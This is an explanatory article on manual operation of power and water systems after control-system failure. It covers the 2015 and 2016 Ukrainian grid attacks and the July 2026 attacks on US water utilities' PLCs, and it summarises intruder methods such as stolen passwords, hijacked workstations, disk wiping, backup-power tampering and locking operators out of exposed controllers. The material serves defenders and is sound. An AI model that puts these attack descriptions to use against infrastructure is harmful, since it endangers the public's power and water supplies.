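# Manual operation and recovery after control-system failure

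## How infrastructure is controlled, and what running it by hand requires

Computers control power grids, pipelines, water systems and large industrial plants. A handful of people in a control room watch screens and send commands to pumps, valves and switches many kilometres away, while small computers at each site make most of the routine adjustments with nobody present. Engineers call this equipment operational technology (OT) to distinguish it from the office computers that handle email and billing. Manual operation means running the pumps, valves and switches by hand after the OT has failed or an intruder has taken it over. Ukrainian grid operators had to do this after a cyberattack in December 2015, and US agencies now urge every operator of critical infrastructure to be able to do it.

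*Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, a fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and three other federal bodies, advises operators in a single bullet point to "practice and maintain the ability to operate OT systems manually" and to routinely test the fail-safes, backups and standby systems that manual operation relies on. Whether a utility can follow this advice depends on the design of its control system, and also on things such as telephones and road traffic.

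### From the screen to the breaker

Suppose a dispatcher, the person on shift in a grid control room, wants to take a transmission line out of service and has to open a circuit breaker at one end of it. A breaker is a switch that can interrupt a line's full current. The dispatcher may first use the energy management system (EMS), the software for analysing the network and balancing generation with demand, to check that the remaining lines can carry the load. The dispatcher then clicks on the breaker's symbol on a screen. The screen is part of the SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition), which runs alongside the EMS and lets the control room see and command distant equipment.

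The accuracy of the EMS depends on the measurements it receives from SCADA. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2017) and the grid reliability body NERC examined how eight volunteer grid organisations would restart after a blackout without SCADA or the EMS. Two of the main analysis tools would stop working altogether: the state estimator, which calculates the present condition of the network, and the contingency analysis, which calculates what would happen if another line or generator were lost.

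When a dispatcher clicks to open a breaker, a control server sends the command to a remote terminal unit (RTU) at the substation by radio, telephone line, cable, fibre or satellite. In a waterworks or factory, the device at the far end is commonly a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and operates pumps, valves or switches. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, a PLC in a SCADA system may do much the same job as an RTU. The RTU then energises a circuit that releases the breaker's mechanism, and the breaker opens. The control server polls its field devices over the same link at fixed intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's examples. The symbol on the screen changes when a reply gives the breaker's new position, so the dispatcher relies on that report and does not see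 the breaker itself.

A protection relay can open the same breaker without any command from the control room. It monitors the current and voltage on the line and trips the breaker within a fraction of a second of detecting a fault, such as a lightning strike. The US Rural Utilities Service's *Design Guide for Rural Substations* (2001) lists breakers that interrupt the current 33 to 83 milliseconds after the trip signal, with the fastest at the highest voltages. If the breaker sticks, a backup timer trips all the adjacent breakers. Engineers usually set that timer to 10 to 20 cycles of the alternating current, or a sixth to a third of a second on a 60-hertz grid. Many lines reconnect automatically in case the fault has passed, but after a set number of failed attempts the breaker usually locks open, and somebody has to find out why.

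Protection therefore outlasts the control room, provided the substation still has battery power for its relays and for the coils that trip its breakers.

"Manual" is ambiguous here. NIST uses "manual mode" for a system under complete human control, which would seem to include a dispatcher clicking on breakers one by one with the automatic functions off. But each click still passes through the server, the link and the RTU, and any of these can fail. Local manual control means operating the equipment by hand at the site, without the remote control system. Even at the site, a touchscreen on the substation wall may send its commands through the controller that has failed. NIST also describes a staged retreat from normal operation with full automation, through emergency operation with operators doing more of the work, to manual operation with no automation. Practising emergency operation from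 the control room does not show that a utility can operate manually on site.

### Three kinds of failure

In a loss of view, operators cannot see the state of the equipment, even if their screens stay on. All the organisations in the FERC study described situations in which the displays stay visible with no working SCADA behind them, for example because the data links from the substations have gone down. MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, notes that the physical process may continue unaffected, and that recovery takes hands-on work at the site, such as a restart. The entry lists the 2025 attacks in Poland, in which intruders damaged RTUs, protection relays and operator workstations, and the distribution companies could no longer communicate with the facility or see what it was doing.

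In a loss of control, operators cannot command the equipment, though they may still receive accurate measurements from it. More often they lose both, because measurements and commands travel over the same link. Local devices keep following their last instructions, so a PLC that regulates the level in a tank keeps regulating toward its last target. This becomes a problem when conditions change and the equipment needs a new instruction that operators cannot send.

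The third kind is a controller that still acts, but wrongly. MITRE's *Manipulation of Control* describes intruders who change set points, the target values a controller is meant to hold, or who send commands to the equipment from their own devices. NIST adds that intruders may feed operators false information to hide the changes or provoke a harmful response. A bad sensor or a programming mistake can also make a controller act wrongly.

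Sending a crew does not solve this third problem by itself. If a worker opens a valve by hand while the controller still has power over it, the controller will close it again. Workers must first switch the equipment to local control, pull the control cable or shut the controller down. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice in July 2026 on separating vital OT from other networks during an incident, and CISA (2026), which co-published it, describes the aim as keeping essential operations going. This isolation shuts out an intruder who is still sending commands, but it does not remove any false set point the intruder has already written into the PLC.

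A crew also cannot assume that the safety system, the separate equipment that shuts a process down when it becomes dangerous, will catch the error. MITRE observes that manufacturers often build safety systems from the same elements as control systems, which exposes the safety systems to some of the same attacks. According to NIST, older safety systems are physically separate from the rest of the plant, but some modern ones exchange data with the control system.

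### What local manual control needs

Running infrastructure by hand requires a physical control, a reading that people can trust, voice contact, people on site, and the knowledge and authority to act, all at once.

The physical control is a handle, lever or push button that moves the equipment without the failed computer. If a pump can be started only from a touchscreen wired to the PLC, and an intruder changes the PLC's password, the crew cannot start the pump even though it works and has power. Physical controls can also be missing in less obvious places. One organisation in the FERC study cautioned that the fuel trucks that supply backup generators may be in garages whose doors need electricity to open.

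Readings cause trouble even when the instruments work. Substation meters generally show amperes, while control centres use megawatts, so the operators in the FERC study keep conversion tables for each voltage level. On a three-phase line the apparent power is √3 × voltage × current, so 400 amperes means about 96 megavolt-amperes on a 138-kilovolt line and about 48 on a 69-kilovolt line. (The figure in megawatts is the same or a little lower, depending on the load.) During a restart the operator is supplying an island, a part of the grid that runs on its own, with only a few generators. An operator who mistakes one line for the other misjudges the load by a factor of two, and connecting the next block of customers may lower the island's frequency until the island collapses. An operator who knows the readings are unreliable has to stop adding customers. The source of a reading also affects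 how far it can be trusted. Some organisations would have technicians read voltages straight from the digital protection relays, which is quick and precise, but the intruders in Poland damaged relays as well as other devices.

During manual operation, voice contact replaces the data link. Reconnecting customers after a blackout takes agreement between the transmission operator, the substation crew and the control room of the power plant, because the plant has to raise its output as the load arrives. Without a working phone or radio, the crew cannot know whether the plant is ready and has to leave the breaker open. All eight organisations feared that overload would cripple the mobile network in a large blackout. Their usual alternative was satellite phones, though some worried about limited bandwidth and delay, and those that direct field crews maintain their own wireless systems. Crowell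 & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a law firm's note on a federal programme announced that May, says operators should assume that telecoms, internet and suppliers may all be unreliable in a crisis.

Crews also have to reach the site, and most of the organisations expected heavy traffic to delay them during a blackout. One has arranged helicopters in case the roads become impassable. An unstaffed substation stays without power until its crew arrives, even if its breaker, meters and radio channel all work.

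Manual operation requires authority to act, which is the requirement planners most easily forget. Black start means restarting a dead grid from generators that need no outside power. At one organisation, the staff of such a generator will start it on their own initiative if they cannot reach the control centre, but they will connect nothing to the grid until the transmission operator directs it. This rule is sensible because sending power into an unprepared network can undo the restart, but it means that a working generator may run at full speed without supplying the grid until the instruction arrives. There may also be too few staff with the right knowledge, because loss of SCADA creates more work than the regular substation staff can cover. Organisations would send people who normally maintain or build lines to take readings, and one was adding refresher training for them.

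All eight organisations told FERC that they could carry out their restoration plans without SCADA or EMS, but most had never included the loss of SCADA in their restoration drills. The few that had done so by 2016 found things to fix, including their staffing arrangements and the forms crews use to record meter readings.

### Takeover time and buffer time

Takeover time is the time from the failure of automatic control until people have the system in a state they can hold. Buffer time is the time the system can go without correct control before service is lost or a limit is passed. People can take over only if

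takeover time < buffer time.

The buffer starts to run down and the takeover time starts to count when control fails, whether or not anyone has noticed. Consider a town whose water tank holds six hours of supply (the numbers here are invented but plausible). The pumps stop, an alarm sounds, the operator spends an hour finding out what is wrong, and a crew needs two more hours to reach the pumps and start them by hand. Takeover takes three hours, so the town's supply is not interrupted. Now suppose the same pumps stop, but a compromised controller reports a normal tank level for the first five hours. The crew still needs two hours, so takeover takes at least seven hours and the tank runs dry. Of the three kinds of failure, wrong control is the hardest to recover from in time, because detection can use up most of the buffer and the controller must also be cut off.

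If any of the five requirements is missing, the takeover time has no upper limit. For example, a crew with no handle to turn cannot take over, however long it waits.

Whether people can take over from a control system has to be judged separately for each function, because a crew may be able to run one function at a substation but not another. A short circuit must be cleared in well under a second, so no crew can replace the relay. Whether people can run other functions depends on how fast the process moves. They have a chance with substation battery power, since the batteries in the FERC study could typically last at least eight hours. But all the organisations in the study thought that full restoration might take more than a day, and longer without SCADA. A substation that waited twenty hours for its turn could therefore spend twelve of them without power for its relays or RTU, and the crew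 would have to get these working again before reconnecting it.

Crews who arrive early can make a substation's battery last longer by switching off non-essential equipment. Several organisations own portable generators and chargers, and some have installed permanent generators at every substation along the path they plan to use to restart the grid.

### Restoring service and restoring the control system

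Restoring power, water or gas service to customers is a separate job from restoring the control system, and different people usually do each. The control system is restored when operators can once more see and command the equipment, and have reason to believe what they see. All eight organisations in the FERC study have IT teams that would work on SCADA and EMS while the grid operators were restoring power.

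Restoring a control system and restoring the service it runs are separate tasks, and either can finish first. When the LockerGoga ransomware struck the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro, the company lost its view of some production systems and, according to MITRE, switched to manual operation, so production could continue while the control system was down. In other cases, operators get their screens back while a damaged transformer keeps the power off. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* describes federal guidance that groups rehearsals for replacing failed components and for moving to manual operation under recovery. The first restores the control system and the second keeps or restores service, so a utility's claim that it can "recover in two days" is unclear unless it specifies which one it means.

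The two jobs affect each other. Several steps late in a grid restart, such as joining the islands together, are riskier without the EMS tools that show what the next failure would do. The organisations in the FERC study said that if SCADA was still down, or if nobody could tell whether the cause of the failure was gone, they might leave the restored areas as separate islands so that a second failure would not black out the whole region again. Customers would have power, but the grid would be less able to withstand another fault.

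Maintaining that state requires staff at the substations. Most organisations planned 12-hour shifts, extending to 16 hours in an emergency. The sites typically have heating and perhaps a cot or two, but not enough food, water or toilets for a long stay, and nearby hotels may have no power.

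## How Ukrainian operators restored power by hand in 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. Investigators describe it as the first publicly acknowledged blackout caused by a cyberattack. Crews went out to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and most customers had power again that evening. Repairing the companies' remote control systems took far longer.

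Most later accounts draw on ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government team that then dealt with attacks on industrial control systems. A US delegation interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations, three that lost power and three that the intruders had entered without affecting operations, but could not independently examine the technical evidence. The other main source is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), which three investigators from the SANS Institute, a security training body, wrote with E-ISAC, the North American power industry's centre for sharing threat information. They worked mainly from public reports, but members of the SANS team had also seen some of the forensic data.

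### Three companies in half an hour

The companies were Prykarpattyaoblenergo, Chernivtsioblenergo and Kyivoblenergo. An oblenergo is a regional company that takes power from the national transmission grid and distributes it to homes and businesses. The intruders had broken into the companies' office networks at least six months earlier, most likely through emails with infected Word and Excel attachments, and collected staff passwords there. They used the passwords to enter the control networks through the companies' remote-access connections, which apparently required only a username and password.

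At about 3:30 p.m. dispatchers saw the cursors on their screens move and open breakers. The attackers had taken over the dispatchers' workstations with remote-desktop software that the companies themselves had installed. According to ICS-CERT, the dispatchers' keyboards and mice stopped responding, but they could still watch what the attackers did. The attackers opened most of the breakers this way, and others by sending commands from their own computers to the server of the distribution management system, the software a distribution company uses to run its network. They didn't need a software flaw for any of this. In *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, Lee and Conway, two of the SANS investigators, point out that the system is meant to open breakers. They estimate that the effort took about 20 people working for 45 minutes.

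In 2015, the Ukrainian control systems acted on wrong instructions. Customers lose power as soon as the breaker supplying them opens, so the buffer time was zero and crews could only shorten the outage.

Accounts differ on which company the attackers hit first. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) states that they attacked Chernivtsioblenergo and Kyivoblenergo at roughly the same time and Prykarpattyaoblenergo about 30 minutes later. Sobczak and Behr's news investigation, *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (2016), reports that the lights went out first in Ivano-Frankivsk, which Prykarpattyaoblenergo serves. If the laboratory is right, Prykarpattyaoblenergo had up to half an hour in which a phone call from either of the other companies could have prompted it to shut off remote access. E-ISAC recommended that Ukraine set up an organisation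 to pass on such warnings.

The US government later blamed the Russian state for the attack, adding the attribution in July 2021 to the public edition of ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*.

### What the attackers did to slow recovery

If the attackers had only opened breakers, the dispatchers could have regained their workstations and closed the breakers from the screen. But the attackers also took destructive steps, which ICS-CERT concluded were meant to interfere with restoration.

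The attackers changed the passwords on key systems so that staff could not log back in. All three companies reported that, near the end of the attack, the attackers ran a program called KillDisk, which erases selected files and corrupts the part of the disk that a computer reads when it starts up. KillDisk hit computers in management, finance and personnel as well as in the control rooms. In at least one case, it also hit the display card built into an RTU.

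The attackers had also tampered with the backup power. An uninterruptible power supply is a battery unit that keeps computers running during a power cut, and many can be managed over a network. At one company, half an hour before the first breaker opened, the attackers scheduled the unit that fed the main data centre to switch off several hours later. When the computers restarted, the damage from KillDisk took full effect. Sobczak and Behr describe a control centre that lost its backup power at 6 p.m. and could not reboot, which may be the same event. In *Lessons Learned from the Power Outage in Ukraine* (2016), Kessler, an energy-sector security specialist, counts two control centres that lost backup power.

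The damage at the substations probably took longest to undo. Commands from the control room reached the substation equipment through serial-to-Ethernet converters, small boxes that translate between the network and the equipment's older serial wiring. The attackers overwrote the built-in software of some of these converters with a corrupt version. Neither the field crews nor the manufacturer could repair them, so the companies had to replace them. Until they did, dispatchers could not operate the affected breakers remotely, even from a working workstation. The E-ISAC team called disabling the converters "blowing the bridges". It also prevented the attackers from reopening those breakers by the same route.

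The attackers also flooded at least one call centre with thousands of automated calls. Idaho National Laboratory says that Kyivoblenergo's was out for three hours, while Sobczak and Behr describe the same problem at Prykarpattyaoblenergo, which asked customers not to call. The E-ISAC team first thought the attackers wanted to hide the extent of the outage from the companies, but later decided that they more likely wanted to frustrate customers. ICS-CERT found that the calls also disrupted coordination inside the company. At one company the attackers disabled the internal telephone server, which cut off the regional offices and substations just when crews needed to talk to the control room. This step was less publicised but may have been worse for the crews than the flood of calls.

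### Closing the breakers

ICS-CERT states that the companies had no plan for an attacker taking over their control systems. Lee and Conway say the operators knew what to do after a lightning strike or an equipment failure, but had never had to consider what to do if somebody else was controlling the system.

According to Idaho National Laboratory, Ukrainian operators took the SCADA systems offline and sent engineers to the substations. A January 2016 SANS assessment describes field staff switching the substations from automatic to manual mode and then closing the breakers by hand. The switch to manual had to come first because the attackers might otherwise have reopened each breaker after the crew closed it.

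Kyivoblenergo told its customers that the intrusion began at 3:30 p.m. and that everyone had power again by 6:56 p.m., just under three and a half hours later. SANS reports outages of three to six hours across the companies. Kessler says that most customers had power back in less than six hours and that the whole outage lasted less than ten, so the often-quoted "six hours" may leave out the slowest cases. Estimates of the customer-hours lost are therefore uncertain too.

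Restoring power in three to six hours was fast for crews who had to visit dozens of sites, and the circumstances helped. The attackers opened breakers without wrecking them, and Idaho National Laboratory found no excessive damage to the grid. They also struck only the regional distribution networks. The national transmission grid feeding the substations presumably stayed live, so crews could reconnect customers by closing breakers, without having to restart generators or balance an island. The attack came in mid-afternoon on a Wednesday, when many of the staff would have been at work. The weather was mild, with highs above 10°C in much of the country, against a December average of about −2°C in Kyiv. Sobczak and Behr note that the warmth lowered the danger to people without heating, and it probably made travel by road easier too.

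Once the breakers were closed, the power stayed on without SCADA. The SANS assessment reports from experience that many utilities have temporarily lost SCADA without an outage. A distribution network keeps delivering power until something changes its state, such as a fault that trips a breaker or an operator who opens one. This is why the companies could keep supplying customers for months with badly damaged control systems.

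### Counting the substations

Published accounts give 27, 30 or more than 50 substations, and the figures do not all count the same thing.

The figure of 27 comes from E-ISAC, which writes that the attack took "at least 27" substations offline across all three companies and that the true number is probably higher. It must be higher, because the same analysis quotes Kyivoblenergo's announcement that it alone lost 30 substations, seven at 110 kilovolts and 23 at 35 kilovolts, serving about 80,000 customers.

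That announcement appears to be the origin of the figure of 30 substations. Kessler applies the figure to the whole attack and cites E-ISAC as a source. Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial networks, pairs 30 substations with 225,000 customers in its essay *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*. The essay probably combines one company's substation count with the customer count for three companies.

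ICS-CERT reports that the attackers remotely operated breakers at more than 50 regional substations. Lee and Conway use the same figure, as does Idaho National Laboratory. It is the best available because it comes from interviews with the companies and covers all three. But some of the substations counted may not have lost supply completely, so crews may have had fewer than 50 to visit before every customer had power again.

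### Almost a year without remote control

The companies restored power in an evening, but restoring their control systems took most of a year. ICS-CERT found all the affected companies still running "under constrained operations" in early 2016. According to Idaho National Laboratory, more than two months after the attack the companies were still operating the substations manually and could not command the breakers remotely. Sobczak and Behr reported in July 2016 that the companies spent months in manual mode because they did not trust their networks enough to return to automated control. Lee and Conway say the companies were without automation for almost a year.

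The delay had at least two causes. The companies had to obtain new converters and rebuild wiped machines, and E-ISAC advises utilities to work out in advance how many spare devices of this kind they would need. The companies also had to convince themselves that the intruders were gone, which was hard because the attackers were still active, and Ukrainian energy companies received another round of infected emails in January 2016. One set was made to look as if it came from the national grid company, Ukrenergo, and a Kyiv security specialist who read it told Sobczak and Behr that it was perfect.

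It is less clear how many staff this took during those months. Lee and Conway call the loss operationally significant but don't quantify it. As a rough guide, keeping one person at each of 50 substations around the clock would take 8,400 hours of work a week, or 210 people on 40-hour weeks, without cover for leave or illness. The companies probably used far fewer, since SANS says that staff went to the substations that required them, and a quiet substation can be left unstaffed for most of the day. But every switching operation that a dispatcher used to do remotely now needed one person on site and another on the telephone to track which breakers were open. Meanwhile, the companies were rebuilding their computers and watching for another attack.

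Customers would hardly have noticed the loss of remote monitoring at the substations, but without it a company learns of a fault later and takes longer to isolate it. An ordinary winter storm would have caused a longer outage than usual, although none of these accounts describes such an outage.

### Kyiv, December 2016

The next attack on the Ukrainian grid, a year later, ended much sooner. Around midnight, about a week before Christmas 2016, attackers struck a transmission station north of Kyiv. According to a WIRED magazine report quoted by OODA Loop, the city lost a fifth of its total power capacity for about an hour. A later WIRED report, quoted by Election Law Blog, says the attackers opened every circuit breaker in the station and Ukrenergo's operators switched the power back on an hour later.

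This time nobody had to move a cursor to open the breakers. The security firm ESET analysed a program it named Industroyer, which is designed to control substation switches and breakers directly. MIT Technology Review's *A Hack Used to Plunge Ukraine Into Darkness* notes that ESET did not confirm that this program caused the outage. Lee and Conway, who call it CRASHOVERRIDE, have no doubt that it did, and say it reduced 45 minutes of work by 20 people to 45 seconds. The difference matters most to defenders at other sites. A company that notices a slower attack in its first few minutes could, in principle, cut off remote access before the attackers reach the last of 50 substations, but it would have no chance of doing so in 45 seconds.

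If the equipment is sound, recovery by hand is no harder after an automated attack, because a breaker opened by a program closes the same way as one an intruder opened with a mouse. The one-hour outage in Kyiv is still weak evidence about manual skill. Ukrenergo had only one station to restore, while the distribution companies had dozens, and the passages quoted in the two blogs don't show whether its operators worked at the station or from a control room.

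Lee and Conway write that the program could load attacks on different types of protection relay. If attackers had disabled the relays first, a crew that closed the breakers would have energised lines with no protection against short circuits. Crews would have to check the relays before closing the breakers, which would slow the restoration.

### Did light automation speed the recovery?

The usual explanation for the quick recovery in 2015 is that Ukraine's grid was old, had been automated only recently, and still had people who knew how to switch by hand. The evidence for these claims varies a good deal.

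The best-supported explanation for the quick recovery is the operators' experience with manual operation. ICS-CERT wrote that the companies' "experience with manual operation of their distribution systems allowed them to quickly recover", and warned that US infrastructure generally relies more on automation. SANS had similarly warned in January 2016 that utilities more dependent on automated dispatch might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. Lee and Conway still attribute the six-hour recovery largely to operators who knew how to run the system manually, and they object to calling it a success of cyber defence. Lee runs Dragos, which sells monitoring software, so he has no commercial reason to credit manual operation.

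These sources are less independent than they look, because Lee and Conway co-wrote the E-ISAC analysis and the January assessment came from the same SANS team. The evidence therefore comes from two groups of investigators, the SANS team and the US delegation, and the delegation relied on interviews with the companies. Staff who have just restored power under attack will naturally credit their own experience, but they may well be right. They had no plan, no working SCADA and poor telephones, and they still finished in an evening. A workforce that had forgotten manual switching probably could not have done that.

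Practice may explain the operators' skill at manual switching better than the grid's age does. Kessler notes that Ukrainian customers routinely lose power, particularly in winter. A company whose lines fail frequently has crews who often switch by hand, however old its computers are. Sobczak and Behr describe the infrastructure as Soviet-era. Older substations tend to have a lever or push button on the breaker, but buyers can order one for a new substation too.

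E-ISAC judged that the three companies were attractive targets because their distribution systems were automated enough for the attackers to open breakers remotely at many substations. This contradicts the claim that the companies had little automation. E-ISAC also concluded that nothing about the attack was inherently specific to Ukraine, although the impact might differ elsewhere. The companies lost dozens of substations in half an hour, but their staff could still work without automation. This is more encouraging for other utilities than the usual account, because it suggests that automation and manual skill can coexist, at least for a while. The Ukrainian case does not show how long the skill lasts once crews stop using it.

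A more automated grid could do worse because it may have fewer staff near each substation, crews who have never closed a breaker without a dispatcher confirming its position on a screen, and equipment that responds only to a computer. It also has more breakers that an intruder can open remotely. Attackers cannot use SCADA to open a breaker that has no remote control, so any parts of the Ukrainian networks that were still unautomated were out of reach. Light automation may therefore have helped keep the outage small, independently of the crews' work.

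A highly automated utility still sends people out after storms, and a crew that can restore a feeder after a fallen tree has most of the skills the Ukrainian crews used. The eight grid organisations in the FERC study believed they could manage without SCADA, though few had drilled for it. A larger and richer utility may also have more vehicles, its own radio network and neighbouring utilities that can lend staff.

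The Ukrainian attacks alone can't show whether a heavily automated utility would take longer to recover, because they offer no comparison. All three companies attacked in 2015 were Ukrainian distributors with experienced crews, and all three recovered. A fair test would need a heavily automated utility that lost its control system during an outage of similar size, with its breakers undamaged and the transmission grid still live. If that utility took twelve hours to recover instead of six, investigators would then need to find out how much of the delay came from travel, phone calls, or crews not knowing how to close a breaker.

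## The July 2026 attacks on US water systems

In the last days of July 2026, attackers locked staff at dozens of US water utilities out of the small computers that monitor and run their pumps, wells and towers. Most customers noticed nothing. One Minnesota town relied on its water tower for a couple of hours. Part of a county outside Atlanta lost pressure, and residents there had to boil their water. Because the attackers used much the same method against utilities with different staff, storage and equipment, the utilities can be roughly compared, which was not possible in the Ukrainian case.

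### How the attackers cut operators off

The fullest official account is *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice dated 30 July from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water. The attackers reached two models of programmable logic controller (PLC) over the public internet, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 from Rockwell Automation. They changed the controllers' IP addresses, which other machines on a network use to find them, and set new passwords. This took little skill. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (McLaughlin, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, describes devices that sat open on the internet, some of them with the factory username and password. CISA (2026) warned that operators, vendors or contractors may have installed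 cellular modems without documenting them, so even a utility with good security could have an exposed controller it didn't know about.

Once a PLC's address changes, the control server gets no reply when it polls the PLC, and operators can no longer see or control the equipment. The new password can then stop a technician at the site from logging in to restore the address. The PLC may still keep running its program.

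Some utilities lost the function of their equipment as well as the ability to monitor it, though the FBI and EPA do not explain how. A likely cause is that some pumps depend on remote readings. For example, a well pump may switch on and off according to the level in a water tower, and if that reading comes over the broken link, the pump's controller no longer receives it.

At least one organisation also found discrepancies at several sites in the ladder logic, the diagram-like language engineers use to program PLCs, and reported modified project files. Restoring the address and password at such a site would leave the altered program running the equipment. The FBI and EPA therefore advise utilities to compare the running program with a known good copy, and to check any backup for malicious logic before loading it. Utilities need a good copy to make that comparison. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues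 Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026), from the water industry's centre for sharing threat information, tells utilities to keep their own, so that the contractor who set up the control system is not the only holder.

### How many systems

On 30 July the FBI and EPA had reports from at least seven states. The Record's *Cyberattacks on water systems expand to 12 states* soon reported at least 12, citing ABC News. CISA gave the first federal count in guidance published on 21 August, according to Paganini's *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (2026). Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* quotes the guidance's figure of "over 100 internet-exposed systems" that attackers targeted in July.

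The headline of SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) refers to these systems as utilities, but one utility can own several exposed systems, and a targeted system need not have failed. Minnesota's state IT agency likewise described 30-odd water systems as "impacted" to mean that investigators had confirmed malicious activity there, as Stengle and Tucker reported for the Associated Press in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (2026). Some of those communities never lost service.

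*Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) combines press reports with analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Its state totals, reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026), add up to 55 attacks in nine states. Minnesota had 36, Michigan nine, Georgia three and New Jersey two, with one each in Alabama, South Dakota, Oregon, Arkansas and Utah. The list is incomplete because it omits Wisconsin, which the FBI identified as an affected state, according to WABE's *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies*.

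Small Wars Journal suggests that the attackers may have singled out Minnesota because of its prominence in this year's US elections, but there may be a simpler explanation. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network setups from third parties, so attackers who had found one weak installation could look for others like it. Minnesota officials were also the first to report incidents, and a state that looks for attacks early will probably find more of them.

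### Four utilities, one night

Braham, a city of about 1,700 people some 70 miles north of Minneapolis, had the most trouble of the Minnesota cities that came forward. On the morning of Monday 27 July, an operator found that the pump at the treatment plant wasn't working. At about 9:30 a.m. the city announced that the plant was offline "for an unknown reason", according to MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026). The attackers had shut down the operating controls, which stopped both the well and the plant and left the town with only the water in its tower. The city asked residents to use as little water as possible because the tower held a "limited quantity", according to a notice quoted by StateScoop. Workers then took manual control of the pump and restored the flow.

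McLaughlin reports that this took a couple of hours, and the trade magazine WaterWorld says the plant was offline for nearly two hours. Stengle and Tucker say the request to save water lasted a few hours, which is consistent with the other accounts if the city kept the request in place until it was sure of the repair. WaterWorld dates the attack to 13 July, also a Monday, but MPR News covered the outage as it happened on 27 July, so the magazine's date is probably wrong.

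None of these accounts gives the time the pump stopped. The attackers hit Plymouth soon after midnight. If they hit Braham at the same hour, the plant may have been idle for nine hours before the city's first announcement. Takeover time is measured from the failure, so Braham's may have been much longer than two hours.

CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026) reports that 14 lift stations in Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb of about 80,000 people, went offline at about 12:30 a.m. Lift stations pump sewage uphill so it can flow onward. Two water towers also stopped sending pressure readings. Michael Thompson, the director of public works, says the city disconnected its systems from outside networks and went to "a full manual operation". Crews restored communications on Tuesday afternoon, about a day and a half after they failed. The City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities*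 (2026) reports no effect on water levels or quality.

Plymouth's manual operation seems to have been mostly inspection. Thompson said in MPR News' *Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems* (2026) that staff had to visit the lift stations and towers to make sure they were running properly. The city described the problem as a loss of communications with equipment on cellular links. The pumps therefore probably kept running under their local controls, and the city probably lost more of its ability to monitor them than to control them. Driving to 16 sites to check them is much easier than switching pumps by hand at 14 stations, which would need somebody at each one every time it filled.

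Maple Plain, a small city west of Minneapolis, lost some automatic control functions early the same morning. The City of Maple Plain (2026) reported that staff followed existing contingency procedures and kept water and sewage services running normally. The mayor still declared a local state of emergency, partly to speed up emergency measures and obtain technical help. The city withheld details for security reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how much work staff had to do by hand.

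The Clayton County Water Authority in Georgia, the largest of the four utilities, had the worst outcome. It serves more than 250,000 people, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Metro Atlanta water system hit by cyberattack possibly linked to Iran* (2026). One of its pump stations failed at about 1 a.m. on 27 July, and pressure dropped in the north of the county. WSB-TV, a local station, reported low pressure or no water for some customers in Forest Park, Lake City, College Park and Morrow. Crews restored the pressure at around 4 a.m. The authority told customers to boil their water and lifted the advice on 28 July after testing the water.

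A week later the authority said that unauthorised cyber activity "may have caused or contributed to" the failure. The CSIS mapping is more definite and describes attackers locking out the operators and shutting the station down. Neither account states whether crews restarted the pumps by hand or got the controller working again.

| Utility | What failed | What staff did | Effect on customers | Time to restore |
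|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braham, Minnesota | Well and treatment plant | Took manual control of the pump | Request to save water | About two hours, probably from discovery |
| Plymouth, Minnesota | Links to 14 lift stations and two towers | Visited the sites | None reported | About a day and a half for the links |
| Maple Plain, Minnesota | Some automatic control functions | Followed contingency procedures | None reported | Not published |
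| Clayton County, Georgia | One pump station | Sent crews; method not published | Low pressure or no water; boil-water advice | About three hours for pressure |

Braham's water service returned long before its treatment plant was back to normal. A week after the attack, the plant was still off the internet, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). The mayor, Nate George, said that nobody could change anything at the plant or in the treatment without being inside it. The public works department has two people. Even if they did nothing else, two 40-hour weeks would cover less than half of the 168 hours in a week, so the plant must run unattended most of the time or they must work a lot of overtime.

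### How stored water buys time

Braham and Clayton County took roughly as long as each other to get their pumps going once somebody was working on the problem. Braham's customers had water in the meantime because the tower was supplying them. For a tank, the buffer time is

buffer time = usable stored volume ÷ (demand − remaining supply).

Suppose a town of Braham's size uses 700 cubic metres of water a day and its tower holds 250 usable cubic metres when the well stops (both numbers are invented). With no other supply, the town has about eight and a half hours of water. If residents cut their use by a third, it has almost thirteen, so an appeal to save water can gain more time than many repairs would. At normal use, a half-full tower would last a little over four hours. An attack at midnight can also stop the pumps that would have refilled the tower before use rises in the morning.

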